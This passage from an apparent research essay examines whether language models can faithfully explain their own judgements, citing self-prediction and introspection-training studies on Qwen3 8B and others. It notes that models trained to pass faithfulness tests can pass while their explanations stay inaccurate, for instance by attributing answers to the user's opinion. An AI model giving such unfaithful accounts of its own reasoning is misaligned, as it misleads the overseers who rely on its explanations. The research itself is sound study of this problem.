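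The kind of prediction may explain much of the difference. Qwen can predict how it would answer a multiple-choice question without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question. Llama has to predict what Qwen would answer, including its mistakes. Similarly, a model could often answer Binder's questions by computing a short answer internally and reporting one property of it. But a model can't easily work out in one step how often a behaviour would occur across 30 long replies to an edited message. The models' failures with longer outputs in Binder's study fit this account.

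The outsider also had more information in the later study, because it read the target's reply, whereas in Binder's study it saw only the question. A reply may reveal enough about what influenced it that information from inside the model adds little.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest instead that privileged access may appear only after more training, because the target's behaviour is so varied that both models may first have to learn what it generally does. They also note that Binder's team found no advantage in a test with hints, using GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. That result counts against the idea that short answers are enough to produce an advantage, so the effect may be fragile.

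A similarity rating is a short answer, so a trained model might well predict its own ratings better than an outsider could. None of these comparisons tested whether the model could also give better reasons for its ratings.

### Learning the test or learning to explain

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that these tests measure only consistency becomes more serious when models are trained to pass them. If a model passes without such training, that is some evidence about its explanations, because nobody selected them for passing. After training, we would expect it to pass whether or not its explanations describe its judgements accurately. The Remy example and Qwen3 8B's habit of attributing its answers to the user's opinion show two ways a model can satisfy part of a test without describing its judgement any better.

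There is also evidence that training can do more than this. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to say whether and how its answer would change without a detail such as a hint. All the labels described the model as it was before training. The researchers penalised changes in the model's ordinary answers, but the answers still changed slightly, so some of the labels no longer fitted the model.

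If the model had only learned to imitate the labels, its explanations should have kept describing its old behaviour. In new cases where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for hints, 82 per cent for judgements of people's conduct and 63 per cent for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations described the old behaviour better than the new.

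The researchers also swapped activations between pairs of hint questions. Swaps that changed the model's answers tended to change its explanations too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. The explanations had evidently come to depend on some of the same computation as the answers. But they were still fixed sentences about a detail the question had pointed out. A model could produce one by working out its answer with and without the hint, which is easier than finding the main reasons for a similarity rating unprompted.

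A researcher who trained a model to explain its ratings would therefore need to evaluate it with a different kind of test. If the model was rewarded for mentioning influential details in descriptions of unnamed animals, the researcher could check whether its explanations helped a reader predict its ratings of named ones. The test should also include cases where an obvious rule gives the wrong answer, such as pairs of sea animals for which class matters more than habitat.

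The researcher would also have to compare the ratings before and after training. If training changes them, even a faithful explanation describes the new model's judgements, which may not be the ones the researcher wanted to understand. Cheah and colleagues measured influence on the original model and did not check how much training had changed its decisions. A penalty like Guo's can limit such changes. When Karvonen and colleagues tried one, Qwen3 8B's ordinary behaviour hardly changed, although its predictions became no more accurate.
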